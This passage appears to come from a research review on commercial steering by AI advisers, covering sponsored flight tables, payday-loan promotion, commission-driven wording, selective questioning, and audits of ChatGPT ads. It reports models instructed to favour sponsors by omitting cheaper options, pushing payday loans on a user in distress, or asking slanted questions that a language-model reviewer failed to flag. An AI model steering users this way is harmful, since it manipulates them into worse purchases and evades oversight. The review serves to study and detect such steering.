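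These percentages depend on another model, GPT-4o, which read each answer and classified its recommendation. When three judges classified the same answers from the open models, the rate without an added request was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. With the request for a table, it was below 2% for all three, so the large reduction doesn't depend on the choice of judge. An early version of the researchers' software gave an original rate of only 4.7%, because the judge ran out of space before giving a verdict.

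### When the adviser chooses the rows

The researchers supplied both flights, so the models had a complete list. A real adviser often runs the search itself and decides which results to show. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest acceptable flight. The adviser finds a sponsored flight for $1,200 and two others for $1,350 and $600, but leaves the $600 flight out of the table and recommends the sponsored one. The user appears to save $150, but their regret is $600, the difference between the sponsored fare and the omitted one. Choosing by price now favours the sponsor, and the table makes the choice look careful.

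The adviser can also leave a column out of a table, such as baggage fees from a table of fares, which could make an expensive ticket look cheap. If the adviser decides what counts as an acceptable schedule, it can rule out the cheapest flight without hiding it.

A table of alternatives is most useful when its rows come from a source the adviser doesn't control. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison sites to limit how much a sponsored adviser can overcharge, which would work as long as the site isn't steering users too. A company that uses a purchasing agent could save the raw search results and compare them with the shortlist, though the results would omit any supplier that the agent worded its search to avoid.

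Maier and colleagues also describe a case where they expect comparison shopping not to help. Repeating another of Wu's tests, they instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, and had a user in financial trouble ask for advice. By a keyword count, the two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A table comparing the sponsoring lenders would probably not have protected this user, whose best option may have been a cheaper kind of loan or no loan.

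### The same offer in different words

Even when the offer stays the same, an adviser can influence the decision through wording. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, built a simulated travel agency to measure this. One language model writes a message recommending a package of flights and a hotel, with instructions to earn as much commission as possible. A fixed template presents the same package by its price, commission rate and extras. A second language model plays the traveller, reads each version and rates how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels. A formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

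(u − p) + m · b ≥ τ · b,

with m = 0.03 · fit + 0.015 · trust − 0.025 · risk + 0.01 · urgency, limited to between −0.05 and 0.05.

Here u is what the package is worth to the traveller, p its price, b the traveller's budget, and τ the share of the budget that the traveller wants to gain from a purchase. The message affects only m.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, τ is 0.1, and the package is worth $80 more than it costs. The traveller wants a gain of $100, so the package falls $20 short. The sales message gets ratings of 0.6 for fit, 0.8 for trust, 0.2 for risk and 0 for urgency. That makes m 0.025, which adds $25, so the traveller accepts. The template gets the same ratings except for a fit of 0, so it adds only $7 and the traveller declines the same package.

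Liu compared the two versions on 143 traveller-package pairs that were close to the threshold. With a Qwen model as the traveller, the sales message turned 12 refusals into acceptances and one acceptance into a refusal, a net gain of 11 acceptances, or 7.69 percentage points. With a Llama model, the change was 3.50 points, which was not significant, though a larger sample of 270 pairs showed a significant change of 2.96 points.

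These figures apply to travellers who were nearly undecided, so the effect across all travellers would be smaller. Commission steering may also not explain the whole effect, because the comparison is with a bare template. A friendly message from an adviser with no commission to earn might also have won over some travellers, but Liu did not test this. It is also unknown whether human travellers would react like the simulated ones.

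Liu notes that the result doesn't measure steering through the agency's choice of package, because both versions recommend the same one. An agency that recommended a poor package in perfectly neutral words would get a steering score of zero.

### Steering with a question

An adviser can also influence the result before it recommends anything, by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers, each facing a choice between two products. One model asks the shopper which of two features matters more, and the shopper answers honestly. A separate recommender, which doesn't know which product is sponsored, then chooses between the products using their details and the shopper's answer.

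In one of Li's examples, the sponsor sells headphones B. Headphones A and B have equally good batteries, but B is more comfortable and A is much better on another feature.

| Product | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Feature not mentioned in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | $114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

An AI adviser choosing between headphones A and B asks two shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more. The first shopper puts 68% of the weight on comfort, 10% on battery life and 22% on a third feature. The second swaps the weights on comfort and the third feature. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the adviser picks B for both. After a small deduction for B's higher price, B is worth 0.80 to the first shopper and A 0.53, while B is worth 0.53 to the second and A 0.76. The conversations are identical, so someone reading them could not tell which shopper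 got the wrong headphones.

Li ran 40 cases with three kinds of instructions for the model asking the question. With neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the model that the platform benefits from the sponsored product, but that it should stay helpful, had no effect. When the instructions told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and avoid its rival's, the rate rose to 70%. The outcome was worse for the shopper in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none.

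The mild instruction had no effect, which matters as much as the rise to 70%. The harmful questions came from an explicit order to ask them, so the test doesn't show that a model would steer this way by itself. Every case also used the same template of two products and one question, and the researcher invented the shoppers' preferences.

The test also shows how an evaluator can miss this kind of steering. A language model reviewed 20 of the conversations with targeted questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although in five of them the shopper had clearly lost out. When it checked whether the questions had covered the important trade-off, it flagged all 20. A review of an adviser's reasoning therefore has to include the questions it failed to ask. In 24 of the 40 cases, the answer to the targeted question left too much doubt about the best product. Following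 up with a neutral question in those cases lowered the average regret to the level of asking neutrally from the start, but made the conversation longer.

### Evidence from products in use

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the search-marketing company SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines which users of the free and low-cost versions see ads. Both studies concern exposure to ads, which a chatbot can show beside its answer without changing what it recommends.

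Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This was a controlled test of models, so it doesn't show that the ads people see in ChatGPT affect its answers.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) comes closest to auditing the recommendations themselves. It examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When recommending products, ChatGPT stated its own preference in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Stating a preference may make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid for the recommendation.

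None of these studies shows that a chatbot in public use steers people to worse products because a company has paid. They don't rule it out either, because the evidence is hard for outsiders to collect. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that the recommended products often changed when someone repeated the same question, so one suspicious answer is weak evidence. To reliably detect an ad that raises a product's share of recommendations from 40% to 50%, an auditor would need nearly 400 answers with the ad and as many without it. The auditor would also have to test the version that customers use. Many tests of models use a programming interface instead, and for the same question, the sources that ChatGPT showed through its interface and in its app overlapped by only 12%.

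The company running the chatbot could find out much more easily. It could choose at random which products to promote, as Salvi and colleagues did, and compare what customers buy. It could also save every option its search returned, including those the chatbot never mentioned. An outside auditor with access to those records could check whether the chatbot left out cheaper or more suitable products when a sponsor's product competed with them.
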